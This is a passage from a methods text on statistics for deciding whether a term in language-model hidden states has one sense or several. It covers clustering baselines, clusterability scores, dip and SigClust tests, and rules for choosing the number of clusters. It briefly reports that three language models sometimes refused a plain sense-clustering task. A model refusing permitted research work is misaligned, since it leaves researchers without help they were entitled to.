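PolyLM is a language model trained from scratch to learn separate vectors for a word's senses. It beat the baseline only on verbs, which have the most senses (2.39 on average). Llama 3.3 also did well on verbs but poorly on other parts of speech. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.7 overall. The Llama models tended to lose track of the task after about 300 sentences, and all three language models sometimes refused to do it or asked for a list of senses. Current models handle long inputs much better. In September 2026, Marques and colleagues still reported the clustering result without revising it and cited no unsupervised method that had since beaten the baseline.

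The BERT test scored low partly because of how it chose the number of clusters. It picked the number between 2 and 15 with the best silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so the method split every word with three or more occurrences, including those with only one sense. X-means, a version of k-means that can return one cluster, came closer to the baseline on nouns (74.8 against 75.2) but did worse on verbs.

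The scoring of older benchmarks also hid the strength of the one-cluster baseline. The combined score for SemEval-2013 multiplies a version of B-cubed by a measure that is zero for a single cluster, so the baseline always scores zero. When Mosolova and colleagues scored SemEval-2010 with B-cubed alone, the baseline got 64.1 and the best system got 52.8, even though most of the words in SemEval-2010 are ambiguous.

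The Russian benchmark of Aksenova and colleagues gives a similar result. K-means on BERT vectors had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.03, below the 0.08 for assigning one sense to every word. The same method scored 0.85 on an older set of mostly homonyms. The Russian benchmark is weaker evidence, because the researchers set k-means to find two clusters per word and few of the nouns had exactly two senses. The baseline's 0.08 comes almost entirely from two nouns with a single sense, *night* and *woman*, on which it scored a perfect 1.

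### Adding examples and dictionary information

Mosolova and colleagues then added unlabelled sentences to the ones they were clustering. These fill gaps between occurrences and can link uses that would otherwise look unrelated. With 10 extra sentences per word from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, the score for plain BERT vectors rose from 71.1 to 72.6. It was 73.5 with 50 extra sentences and 73.6 with 150, the same as the baseline.

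Sentences written by language models helped less. The researchers showed GPT-4o each original sentence and asked for three more that used the word in the same sense. Adding these roughly 46,000 sentences raised the score to 72.4, slightly below the score with about 11,000 sentences from Wikibooks. Sentences that imitate an existing use may add little variety.

Only systems that used Wiktionary beat the baseline overall. The best reached 75.7. Its researchers trained BERT further so that Wiktionary's example sentences for the same sense had similar vectors. They also added these examples to the clustering and forced those with the same sense into the same cluster. Finally, they set the number of clusters to the number of senses in Wiktionary.

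With plain BERT and 150 extra sentences, adding the dictionary's examples and forcing them together lowered the score slightly, to 73.3. Also taking the number of clusters from the dictionary raised it to 74.4, and the further training accounted for the rest of the gain.

On the test set, the best dictionary-aided system scored 76.0, and putting all uses in one cluster scored 74.4. Adding 150 extra sentences raised plain BERT's score to 74.0, which is above the 72.7 of PolyLM, the most elaborate earlier method, but still below the one-cluster score.

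### Using these results for an invented term

The baseline result depends on how many senses ordinary words have and how unevenly those senses are used. Nobody has measured either for invented terms, so the result doesn't show that they have one sense. If a term has two equally common senses, a single cluster scores only 0.67. The result does suggest that clustering tends to split uses into too many clusters, so the analyst should start from one cluster and look for independent evidence before accepting more.

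Readers can supply some of that evidence by sorting a sample of occurrences into groups without seeing the clusters. The analyst can then compute the B-cubed F-score against the readers' groups, both for the clustering and for a single cluster containing every occurrence. If the clustering scores lower than the single cluster, it isn't a useful description of how the term is used, however neat it looks. A higher score is only as reliable as the readers, so at least two should sort the same sample.

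Adding examples is the part of Mosolova and colleagues' method that transfers most easily. An analyst with access to the model can run it on more tasks and collect further occurrences of the term. Letting the term appear naturally is better than asking for sentences that contain it, because corpus sentences worked better than model-written ones and a model told to use "marinade" may write about cooking. The new tasks should resemble the ones that produced the original traces, or the added occurrences may include uses absent from those traces. Sampling many continuations from the same starting text would mostly add near-copies.

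Extra sentences may help less with an invented term than they did in the benchmark. They help most with words that occur only a few times, as many SemCor words do, and a term with 100 occurrences already has a fairly dense sample. However, a term from a closed model may have only a handful of published occurrences, and outsiders can't produce more from the same version of the model.

An invented term has no dictionary entry to supply the number of senses or to train better vectors. Readers' judgments could partly replace the forced links by keeping together pairs that every reader rates as identical, but those links had little effect in the benchmark. Training the vectors further on these judgments would be risky, because they would then partly reflect what the readers already believed.

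For a sample of 30 to 200 occurrences, average linkage with cosine distance is a sensible first choice. It can handle senses that differ in frequency, gives the same result every time and shows the order of the merges, so a reader can check what each split separates. A mixture model is a useful second test because it uses different assumptions. If the two methods group many occurrences differently, the groups probably depend more on the algorithm than on how the language model uses the term.

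## Measuring whether a term has one diffuse sense or several tight ones

Here are two sets of eight points on a line:

A = −5, −4, −4, −3, 3, 4, 4, 5

B = −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7

With two clusters, k-means splits both sets at zero and puts the centres at −4 and 4. The cluster sizes are also the same, although A has a wide gap in the middle and B has none. The sets differ in the squared distances from the points to their cluster centres. In A, these add up to 4, while the squared distances to the centre of the whole set add up to 132, so 3% of the spread remains within the clusters. In B, the sums are 40 and 168, so 24% remains.

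Whether 24% is low depends on what halving a single group would leave. Halving an evenly filled line leaves 25% of its squared spread, because each half is half as long. Halving a bell curve leaves 1 − 2/π, or about 36%. B's 24% is almost exactly what an evenly filled line would give, so B shows no sign of two groups. A term whose occurrences looked like B would have one diffuse sense, rather than the two tight senses of a term whose occurrences looked like A.

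### Three measures of clusterability

Clusterability is how strongly a set of points falls into separate groups. McCarthy and colleagues took three measures of it from machine-learning theory and applied them to word meanings. All three start from the best k-means clustering for a given number of clusters $k$.

The variance ratio divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them:

$$VR = \frac{\sum_j p_j \lVert c_j - c \rVert^2}{\sum_j p_j\, \sigma_j^2}$$

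Here $p_j$ is the share of occurrences in cluster $j$, $c_j$ is the cluster's centre, $\sigma_j^2$ is the average squared distance of its members from that centre, and $c$ is the centre of all the occurrences. The worst pair ratio uses only two distances. It divides the smallest distance between points in different clusters by the largest distance between points in the same cluster. Separability measures how much an extra cluster helps:

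$$SEP = \frac{L_k}{L_{k-1}}$$

where $L_k$ is the smallest total squared distance possible with $k$ clusters. A low value means that the last cluster removed much of the remaining spread.

| Measure, with two clusters | Set A | Set B | Sign of clear groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 32 | 3.2 | High |
| Worst pair ratio | 3 | 0.33 | High |
| Separability | 0.03 | 0.24 | Low |

With two clusters, separability is the share of the spread that the split leaves, and the variance ratio is 1/SEP − 1, so reporting both adds nothing. With more clusters, the two measures behave differently. Cutting an evenly filled line into $k$ equal parts leaves $1/k^2$ of the spread. As $k$ goes from two to three to four, the variance ratio therefore rises from 3 to 8 to 15 and separability rises from 0.25 to 0.44 to 0.56, although the line has no gaps. Scores are therefore comparable only between words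 with the same number of clusters.

The worst pair ratio is the most fragile of the three. Adding one point at 0 to set A lowers it from 3 to 0.6, close to the value for B. Separability rises from 0.03 to 0.13, still well below 0.24. Even words with well-defined senses have some stray uses, as *sanction* does, so a measure that depends on the two worst pairs is a poor choice for an invented term.

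### Checking the measures against human ratings

To test whether these measures reflect meaning, McCarthy and colleagues compared them with ratings of sentence pairs for 45 words. They represented each sentence by the substitutes people had suggested for the word, rather than by a language model's vectors. One version used English paraphrases and the other used Spanish translations. For a sentence about the handover of two posts, three people suggested "position", two "job" and one "role", so its vector has the values 3, 2 and 1 for those words and zeros elsewhere. The researchers chose human substitutes to test the measures on the cleanest data available.

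The number of clusters came from linking sentences with similar lists of substitutes and counting each connected set as a group. For *post* this gave four groups: mail, poles, jobs and a single sentence about a border post. Some words formed only one group, particularly with the translations. These were left out because none of the measures is defined for one cluster, so the test excluded some of the words whose uses are hardest to separate.

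The researchers also tried a fourth measure, the agreement between the two versions. If a word has clear senses, paraphrases and translations should divide its sentences the same way. They scored agreement with the paired F-score, which counts pairs of sentences that both versions group together, and with the V-measure, which is high when each group in one version corresponds to one group in the other. As a baseline, they let groups overlap and counted how many groups the average sentence belonged to.

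They derived two standards from the ratings. One is the share of ratings in the middle of the five-point scale, from 2 to 4, which should be low for a word with clear senses. The other is how well the annotators' ratings correlate with each other, which should be high. The share of middle ratings is the more direct standard, since annotators can also agree that two uses are partly alike. These are the average rank correlations among words with similar numbers of groups:

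| Measure | With the share of middle ratings | With annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Variance ratio | −0.48 | 0.37 |
| Worst pair ratio | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Two versions, paired F-score | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Two versions, V-measure | −0.12 | 0.49 |
| Overlap baseline | 0.05 | −0.16 |

All the averages have the expected sign, but the samples are small. For example, the paired F-score's 0.54 is the average of 0.90 for five words and 0.18 for 29 words. Separability and the variance ratio were the most consistent, and they also did best when the researchers put all the words into one regression. In that regression, the number of groups on its own predicted neither standard, so counting a word's clusters does not show how distinct they are.

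*Fire* and *solid* illustrate this, because the paraphrases divide each into two groups. For the verb *fire*, one group has substitutes like "shoot" and "discharge", the other has substitutes like "sack" and "dismiss", and the groups share none. The translations split the ten sentences exactly the same way. For *solid*, both groups include "strong", "sound" and "firm", and the translations put nine of the ten sentences together. Separability is 0.12 for *fire* and 0.58 for *solid*, and the annotators gave middle ratings 17% of the time for *fire* and 63% for *solid*.

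The verb *draw* shows why two terms need the same number of clusters before their variance ratios can be compared. Its ten sentences formed seven groups, which gives it a variance ratio of 8.5, above the 7.2 for *fire*. But 53% of its ratings were in the middle, and its separability is poor, at 0.69.

An analyst could also compare two groupings of the data for an invented term, such as clusters of hidden states and groups that readers made without seeing the clusters. The two groupings should come from different sources, not from two layers of one model.

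### Why average similarity is not enough

A simpler measure needs no clusters at all. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a word's occurrences at one layer:

$$SelfSim(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of occurrences and $x_i$ is the vector of occurrence $i$. It is tempting to read a low value as a sign of several senses. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, tested how far this works, using 836 English words from a corpus with labelled senses. Half of the words have one dictionary sense, like *hotel*, and half have several, like *room*.

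Each single-sense word had one set of ten sentences, and each word with several senses had three. In the first of the three sets, every sentence used the word in the same sense, such as *room* meaning a chamber. The second was a random sample, in which the main sense made up 71% on average. The third was balanced to include as many senses as possible, which reduced the main sense to 47%.

At every layer of BERT, self-similarity was highest for the single-sense words, followed by the same-sense sets, the random sets and the balanced sets. The drop from random to balanced sets would be expected if the measure reflects the mix of senses. But the same-sense sets also scored lower than the single-sense words, so an ambiguous word's vectors vary more even when every use has the same meaning. The researchers suggest that the vectors reflect the more varied contexts in which these words appeared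 during BERT's training.

This is a problem for ordinary words that a model uses in a new way. "Seat" has several senses in English, so its vectors in the card-puzzle traces might vary a lot even if the model always uses it in the same sense.

Word frequency also complicates the measurement, because common words tend to have more senses. A classifier that used only BERT's self-similarity could tell whether a word had one sense or several with 76% accuracy, but one that used only word frequency reached 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Garí Soler and Apidianaki balanced the words for frequency, English words with more senses still had lower self-similarity, so self-similarity doesn't just reflect frequency.

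There is also a mathematical reason why an average can't distinguish a diffuse sense from several tight ones. If we shrink set B by about 11%, its total squared spread becomes 132, the same as A's. The average squared distance between two points is then 37.7 in both sets, yet only A has a gap. The same applies to hidden states. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

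so the average cosine depends only on the average squared distance, and therefore only on the total spread. Two tight clusters far apart can have exactly the same self-similarity as one broad cloud.

Self-similarity is still useful for recognising a single tight sense if the analyst has a baseline. A value of 0.6 means little in a layer where random pairs of different words score 0.5. Garí Soler and Apidianaki subtract the average for such random pairs, which makes layers and models easier to compare. For an invented term, single-sense words from the same traces would be a good second baseline. If the term scores as high as they do, it probably has one tight sense. If it scores much lower, the analyst has to look for gaps.

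### Clusterability in BERT's vectors

Garí Soler and Apidianaki also repeated the earlier clusterability test with vectors from language models. They used 56 words with ten rated sentences each and let the silhouette score set the number of clusters, then used the same score as an extra measure of clusterability. With average-linkage clusters of BERT's vectors, the results were as follows:

| Measure | With annotator agreement | With the share of middle ratings |
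|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.69 | −0.44 |
| Separability | −0.48 | 0.43 |
| Variance ratio | 0.33 | −0.32 |

They then clustered the human ratings to see what the best possible data would give. The silhouette's correlations strengthened only to 0.80 and −0.48, so BERT's vectors came fairly close. BERT's vectors also did better than people's substitutes, whose correlations reached at most 0.34 and 0.38 in absolute value on the same words. BERT's own substitutes never got above 0.15, which is another reason to use a model's substitutes to describe clusters rather than to find them.

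These figures are probably a little too high, because each comes from the best-performing layer. They may also not carry over from BERT, which is bidirectional, to the causal models that write reasoning traces. The study's two other systems, ELMo and context2vec, showed no significant correlation. Before relying on a clusterability score for an invented term, an analyst should check that the score separates ordinary words with clear senses from vague ones in the same model.

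### Testing for more than one group

A small sample from a single group can have a gap by chance. Significance tests estimate how often a single group would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If this probability, the p-value, is below a threshold such as 0.05, the analyst rejects the hypothesis of a single group.

The dip test does this for points on a line. Let $F(x)$ be the share of points at or below $x$. The dip is the distance between $F$ and the closest curve $G$ that belongs to a distribution with a single peak:

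$$D = \min_{G}\, \max_x\, |F(x) - G(x)|$$

where the distance between two curves is their largest vertical difference. Set A has a large dip because $F$ is flat across the gap, which no single-peaked distribution can match. An evenly filled line counts as having one peak, so a diffuse sense shaped like B passes as one group.

The dip test works on one-dimensional data, so the analyst must first reduce the hidden states to one dimension, for example by taking the distances between all pairs of points. In set A, 12 of the 28 distances are between 0 and 2, and the other 16 are between 6 and 10. In set B, the distances run from 2 to 14 without a break, and larger distances are steadily rarer. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein, 2016) reports results for this method on 17,000 simulated datasets with at most ten dimensions. The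 test found multiple groups in at least 97.9% of the datasets that had them and never found them in a single bell-shaped cloud.

Laborde, Stewart and colleagues (2023) found in *Sparse clusterability* that the method works much less well on real data with thousands of dimensions. In five biological datasets with known groups, the dip test on pairwise distances detected no groups. It did better on the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. For blood cells of several types, the p-value was 0.919 with distances and practically zero with the first component. But on two of the datasets, every test they tried failed. One of these had 50 tumours in four groups, with 1,750 measurements per tumour, which is similar in size to a typical sample of an invented term. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a term has one sense, because the sample may be too small or the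 senses too close together.

A rare sense is also easy to miss. When Ackerman and colleagues added a few outliers to a single cloud, the dip test still found one group, while the Silverman test found several. This test smooths the data until only one peak is left, and rejects the hypothesis of a single group if that takes a lot of smoothing. Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein (2018) later compared such methods in *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster*, and argue that whether a few distant points count as a cluster depends on the purpose. If an investigator wants to know whether "watchers" ever means human readers, three such uses out of sixty matter, so the Silverman test is the better choice. Someone still has to read the three passages, since they could be slips.

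### Comparing the data with simulated clouds

Another approach is to simulate data from a single group. The best-known version, SigClust, uses the same quantity as the opening example, the share of the spread left after the best split into two. As Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, the analyst computes this share for the real data and estimates how much the data vary in each direction. The analyst then draws many samples of the same size from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same variation and splits each one in two. The p-value is the proportion of simulated samples that leave a share at least as small as the real data's.

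Simulation is necessary because the 36% for a bell curve applies only on a line. In more dimensions, the best split of a bell-shaped cloud leaves

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$ and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. If the main direction accounts for 20% of the variance, a single cloud leaves 87%. Two real senses could leave 75%, which would look hopeless next to the figures for sets A and B but would be well below what one cloud gives. The formula is for an unlimited number of points. With thirty points in thousands of dimensions, the best split leaves less than this by chance, so the simulated samples must be as small as the real one.

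The variances are hard to estimate from so few points. Huang and colleagues show that the original method produces many false positives when one direction has much larger variance than the rest, and propose a correction. Because of their rogue dimensions, hidden states should be standardised before the analyst runs the test.

A more basic problem is that SigClust can mistake one diffuse sense for several, because it only tests whether a group fits a single bell-shaped cloud. Rejecting that shape doesn't show that there are two groups. Splitting an evenly filled line in half leaves 25% of the variance within the halves, compared with 36% for a bell curve, so with enough points the test would reject the line. A word like *like*, whose uses change by small steps, could therefore get a low p-value without having any gap. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal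 Null Distribution* (2016) replaces the bell-shaped cloud with a more general single-peaked one. SigClust can also fail when groups are uneven. In an example from *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023), it could not confirm a split between a main group and a few outliers.

It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of test. If SigClust rejects a single cloud and the dip test also finds more than one peak, that is good evidence of separate groups. If only SigClust gives a low p-value, the occurrences may form one group with an unusual shape, which could be a diffuse sense.

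### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

A common mistake is to cluster the occurrences and then use an ordinary test to check whether the clusters differ. They always will, because the algorithm separates occurrences that differ. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) calls this "double dipping". *Two-cluster test* (2025) gives the example of a single bell-shaped cloud cut in half by a line. A standard test for whether the halves come from the same distribution gives a p-value of 0, while a test that accounts for the clustering gives 0.853.

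The error is large in practice. In simulations from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), the standard test declared a difference between clusters with the same true mean 85% to 100% of the time. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) reports the same problem in real data, with p-values of 0.000 for every feature in data chosen to have no groups.

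Clustering half of the data and testing the other half does not validly test whether the clusters differ, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. The analyst still has to assign the held-out points to clusters by their position. If points on the left go to one cluster and points on the right go to the other, the two sets will differ even if all the points come from one cloud.

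Their own solution is to compare the observed distance only with distances large enough for the algorithm to have returned the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters are 4 units apart, and the minimum is 2.8. They therefore calculate how often the distance would be 4 or more among datasets in which it is at least 2.8. An ordinary test also includes the smaller distances, which makes 4 look more surprising than it is. This first version requires the analyst to know how much the data vary. Chen and Gao remove that requirement, but their test needs more occurrences in the two clusters than there are dimensions. With thirty occurrences, the analyst would first have to reduce the hidden states to a few dimensions.

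Even a valid test of this kind can't distinguish one diffuse sense from several tight ones, because it only compares averages. In the model of Gao and colleagues, every observation can have its own true mean. If the uses of a term vary continuously from one extreme to the other, the two halves do have different averages. The test correctly detects this difference, but it doesn't show whether there is a gap between the halves.

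Splitting the data does work if the analyst uses the held-out half only to look for a gap between the clusters. The analyst clusters the occurrences from half of the traces, draws a line through the two centres, and measures where each occurrence from the other half falls along that line. The analyst then applies the dip test to these positions. This avoids Gao and colleagues' objection because it doesn't require assigning the held-out occurrences to clusters. The split should be by trace, so that no trace contributes to both halves. With only fifteen occurrences in each half, though, the test will detect only very clear gaps.

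### Reporting a graded result

The measures place a word on a scale, and McCarthy and colleagues set no point at which it stops having separate senses. They think this depends on what the description is for. Reporting only "one sense" or "two senses" hides how close the result was, so it is better to give the score and something to compare it with.

The most useful comparison is with ordinary words from the same traces, some with clear senses and some vague. They should have the same number of occurrences and clusters as the invented term, and the analyst should read them at the same layer. In a made-up example, "watchers" has a separability of 0.80 for two clusters, compared with 0.55 for *function*, which has clear senses, and 0.84 for *thing*, which is vague. These scores would put "watchers" near the vague end. If 15% of simulated single clouds also scored 0.80 or lower, there would be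 no good evidence of two groups.

The report should also include a range for the score. The analyst can get one by recomputing the score a few hundred times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the traces. Drawing traces with replacement is more common but risky here, because it puts duplicates in the sample, and these look like tight clusters.

It is also worth plotting where the held-out occurrences fall along the line between the centres. Two tight senses should give two groups with few occurrences between them, while a diffuse sense should fill the middle. The plot must exclude the occurrences that determined the line, because with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen points, even a meaningless split looks clean along the line drawn from it.

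A single score can also hide differences in how well a word's meanings separate. McCarthy and colleagues note that some meanings may be distinct while others overlap. "Redwood", for example, might have a tight group of uses for the organisation, while its uses for a dataset and for a style of test blend together. The analyst should then report the separation for each pair of clusters.

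## Choosing the number of clusters

Increasing the number of clusters, $k$, always reduces the within-cluster spread $W_k$, the total squared distance from a term's occurrences to their cluster centres. The spread reaches zero when every occurrence has its own cluster, so an analyst can't choose $k$ by minimising it. An old rule of thumb is to plot $W_k$ against $k$ and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. Bai and Chu (2024), in *A Graph-based Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters*, show why this is unreliable for high-dimensional data like hidden states. In their simulation of three well-separated groups, the elbow at three faded as the number of dimensions rose from 2 to 500, even though k-means still sorted over 95% of the points correctly when told to find three groups.

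### Silhouette

The silhouette, which Rousseeuw (1987) introduced in *Silhouettes*, compares how close each occurrence is to its own cluster and to the next one:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the average distance from occurrence $i$ to the other members of its cluster, and $b_i$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. An $s_i$ near 1 means the occurrence lies well inside its cluster, and an $s_i$ near 0 means it lies between two clusters. The analyst averages $s_i$ over all occurrences and chooses the $k$ with the highest average.

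$b_i$ is undefined with only one cluster, so the search has to start at two, and a term with a single sense will always be split into at least two clusters.

Evenly spread points can still have a fairly high average silhouette, so the analyst can't rely on a low score to warn that there are no separate clusters. When each set is split in two, set A scores 0.87 and set B scores 0.54, although B has no gap. The silhouette rule would also choose two clusters for B, since three score about 0.44 and four score 0.40. A long, evenly filled line with very many points would score 0.63 when cut in half. An analyst using the silhouette should therefore compare the term's best score with the scores of simulated single clouds or of single-sense words from the same traces, and keep one cluster unless the term's score is clearly higher.

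### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the data with reference samples that have no groups, usually points scattered evenly over the same range. The gap is

$$\text{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k^*] - \log W_k$$

where $W_k^*$ is the within-cluster spread of a reference sample and $E^*$ is the average over all of them. The rule picks the smallest $k$ for which

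$$\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$$

where $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation between the reference samples. An extra cluster has to reduce the spread clearly more than it would in data without groups. $W_1$ exists, so this rule can return one cluster.

Going from one cluster to two lowers $\log W$ by 3.5 in set A and by 1.4 in set B. Splitting points spread evenly along a line into two equal halves lowers it by $\log 4$, which is also about 1.4. The gap statistic would therefore give two clusters for A and one for B.

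The gap statistic has trouble with rare senses. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated two bell-shaped groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart. The rule found both groups only when the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. With 1,360 points in one group and 170 in the other, it returned a single cluster. The limit depends on the distance between the groups, but at this distance the rule would miss a sense with less than about a seventh of the occurrences.

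In another of their simulations, with 100 dimensions, the gap kept rising with every extra cluster, so the rule never stopped. Using $W_k$ instead of its logarithm made the rule stop, but then it could find two unequal groups only if the larger was less than twice the size of the smaller.

An answer of one cluster can also come from noise. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* notes that the 2001 rule gives one cluster whenever the standard errors are all larger than the differences between successive gaps. The software offers several other stopping rules, and on one set of example values from the documentation, they give three, five or six clusters. By default, the function also adds up plain distances instead of the squared distances that Tibshirani and colleagues proposed. A report that mentions only "the gap statistic" omits the stopping rule and the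 type of distance, both of which can change the answer.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a clustering for fitting the data and penalises it for every number it has to estimate. Pelleg and Moore (2000), in *X-Means*, used it to decide when k-means should split a cluster. Hamerly and Elkan, in *Learning the k in k-means*, give the formula as

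$$BIC = L - \frac{p}{2}\log n, \qquad p = k(d+1)$$

where $L$ is the log-likelihood of the data if each cluster is a round bell-shaped cloud, $n$ is the number of occurrences and $d$ the number of dimensions. X-means keeps the clustering with the highest BIC, which may have only one cluster.

With thousands of dimensions, the penalty for another cluster is large, but the possible gain in likelihood also grows with the number of dimensions. If we ignore some small terms, X-means accepts a split when it lowers $\log W$ by more than about $(\log n)/n$, which is a fall in $W$ of about 11% for 30 occurrences and 5% for 100. Halving a single bell-shaped cloud with 20% of its variance in one direction lowers $W$ by about 13%, so X-means would probably split it at either sample size.

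Hamerly and Elkan found this kind of over-splitting with X-means. On simulated data with five stretched clusters in 8 or 32 dimensions, it always returned 20 clusters, the most they allowed. On images of handwritten digits, which have ten classes, it returned 715 clusters, and 369 of these held a single image.

Their alternative, G-means, starts with one cluster and splits it in two. It then tests whether the points' positions along the line through the two new centres fit a bell curve. If they do, it undoes the split. G-means correctly found the five stretched clusters and returned 31 clusters for the digits. It can stop at one cluster, but like SigClust it may split a diffuse sense. The analyst would also have to reduce the hidden states to a few dimensions first, because the test uses the same points that determined the line.

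### Prediction strength

If clusters are real, a second sample should show them too. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, split the data into a training half and a test half and cluster each separately. They then assign the test points to the nearest training centres and check whether points that share a test cluster stay together:

$$ps(k) = \min_{j}\ \frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)} \sum_{i \ne i' \in A_j} D_{ii'}$$

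Here $A_j$ is a cluster in the test half, $n_j$ is its size, and $D_{ii'}$ is 1 if the training centres put $i$ and $i'$ in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The score is a minimum over clusters, so it equals the value for the least reproducible one. Tibshirani and Walther average the score over several random splits and choose the largest $k$ whose average reaches a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. $ps(1)$ is always 1, so the method returns one cluster when no larger $k$ reaches the threshold.

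In simulations, prediction strength gave the right number of clusters in all 50 trials with a single group in ten dimensions, and in all 50 with three groups of 33 points in 1,000 dimensions. In the three-group trials, the gap statistic was right in 8 and returned one cluster in 30. But with four overlapping groups, prediction strength found all four only once and returned one cluster 35 times. Related senses of an invented term may well overlap like this.

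The method can also reproduce a split where the data has no gap. A round cloud of points can be cut in two in any direction, so clustering each half of the data separately usually gives different cuts. A long cloud has one obvious cut, across the middle, so both clusterings will give the same one. Tibshirani and Walther prove that the score drops when $k$ is too large, but only for well-separated round groups in more than one dimension. When they simulated two long clusters, prediction strength with k-means chose two clusters in 27 of 50 trials and four in 19, presumably because k-means cut each long cluster in half. A diffuse sense that varies mainly in one direction could therefore pass as two clusters, and only a test for a gap would reveal the error.

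Halving the data also makes rare senses harder to find. If 4 of the term's 100 occurrences have a particular sense, one of the halves will contain at most one of those 4 about 62% of the time. The split should again be by trace.

Tibshirani and Walther also score each occurrence by the share of the other occurrences in its test cluster that are assigned to the same training centre. Occurrences with low scores are worth reading because they lie where the clusters meet.

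### Stability under resampling

Stability methods cluster many overlapping subsamples instead of two separate halves. In the version by Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon, which Tibshirani and Walther describe, the analyst draws 100 pairs of subsamples and clusters each by average linkage. For the occurrences that both subsamples contain, the two clusterings can be compared with the Jaccard coefficient

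$$J = \frac{N_{11}}{N_{11} + N_{10} + N_{01}}$$

where $N_{11}$ counts the pairs of occurrences that both clusterings put together, and $N_{10}$ and $N_{01}$ count the pairs that only one of them does. The analyst raises $k$ until the values stop bunching near 1 and spread out, and chooses the last $k$ before that happens. If they already spread out at two, the answer is one cluster.

The spread can come too early, because a $k$ below the true number may force the algorithm to merge different groups in different subsamples. It can also come too late. With ten real clusters, for example, setting $k$ to eleven splits only one of them, so the similarity stays around 0.9. A late spread is unlikely to matter for an invented term, which will rarely have that many senses. A long cloud of points is a more serious worry, since subsamples will agree on cutting it across the middle, just as separate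 halves of the data do.

Other versions differ in what they compare. According to *Simultaneous Estimation of Number of Clusters and Feature Sparsity* (2019), Levine and Domany compare each subsample with the full data, while Fang and Wang compare pairs of bootstrap samples. Bootstrap samples are riskier here because they contain duplicates.

### How the rules compare in many dimensions

Bai and Chu tested several rules on simulated data with 400 dimensions and three or four true groups. They used k-means throughout, and it sorted over 95% of the points correctly when given the true number. These are the correct answers out of 100 trials for each kind of data:

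| Rule | Unequal spreads | One distant group | Unequal sizes | Correlated dimensions | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap, even reference | 1 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Gap, reference aligned with the data's main directions | 0 | 93 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| BIC with a Gaussian mixture | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| Bai and Chu's graph method | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

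The silhouette gave the wrong number of clusters in all 500 trials. It usually gave two, probably because one large division hides the smaller ones. With groups of 200, 150 and 50 points, it gave between seven and ten. The gap statistic's results depended heavily on the reference distribution, and neither of the two tested was reliable across all five kinds of data.

Bai and Chu's own method links nearby points in a graph and counts the links that stay inside a cluster. It compares this count with the count expected if the cluster labels were shuffled, and chooses the $k$ with the largest standardised difference. Using close neighbours avoids the main problem with many dimensions, that most distances become nearly equal. But the method starts at two clusters, so it can't tell when a term has only one sense. Its perfect record also comes from simulations that Bai and Chu chose, with at least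 50 points in every group.

For an invented term, prediction strength and the gap statistic seem the best rules to start with, because both can return one cluster and they fail in different ways. The analyst should run them on the data projected onto a few main directions as well as on the full vectors. If both return two clusters and a gap test on held-out traces supports that result, there is reasonable evidence for two senses. If they return different numbers, reporting both is better than picking one.

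### Fixed numbers

Much of the earlier work gave every word the same number of clusters. Amrami and Goldberg used seven, and PolyLM used eight. Seven is nearly twice the average number of senses per word in SemEval-2010, but the benchmarks penalise the excess only slightly. Abdine and colleagues note that one of the two measures in the SemEval-2010 score favours large numbers of clusters. Similarly, Mosolova and colleagues note that one SemEval-2013 measure rises when a method divides a single sense into several pure clusters.

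Abdine and colleagues also tried setting the number of clusters for each word from an estimate of how many meanings it has. They tested this with vectors from three models on two benchmarks, and the score rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three. For example, it rose from 51.1 to 52.6 for BERT-large on SemEval-2010 and fell from 35.2 to 32.2 for RoBERTa-large on SemEval-2013.

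A fixed number of clusters can be good enough for a benchmark, but it gives no evidence about how many senses a word has. With 30 occurrences of an invented term, seven clusters would hold an average of about four occurrences each.

### Methods that set the number themselves

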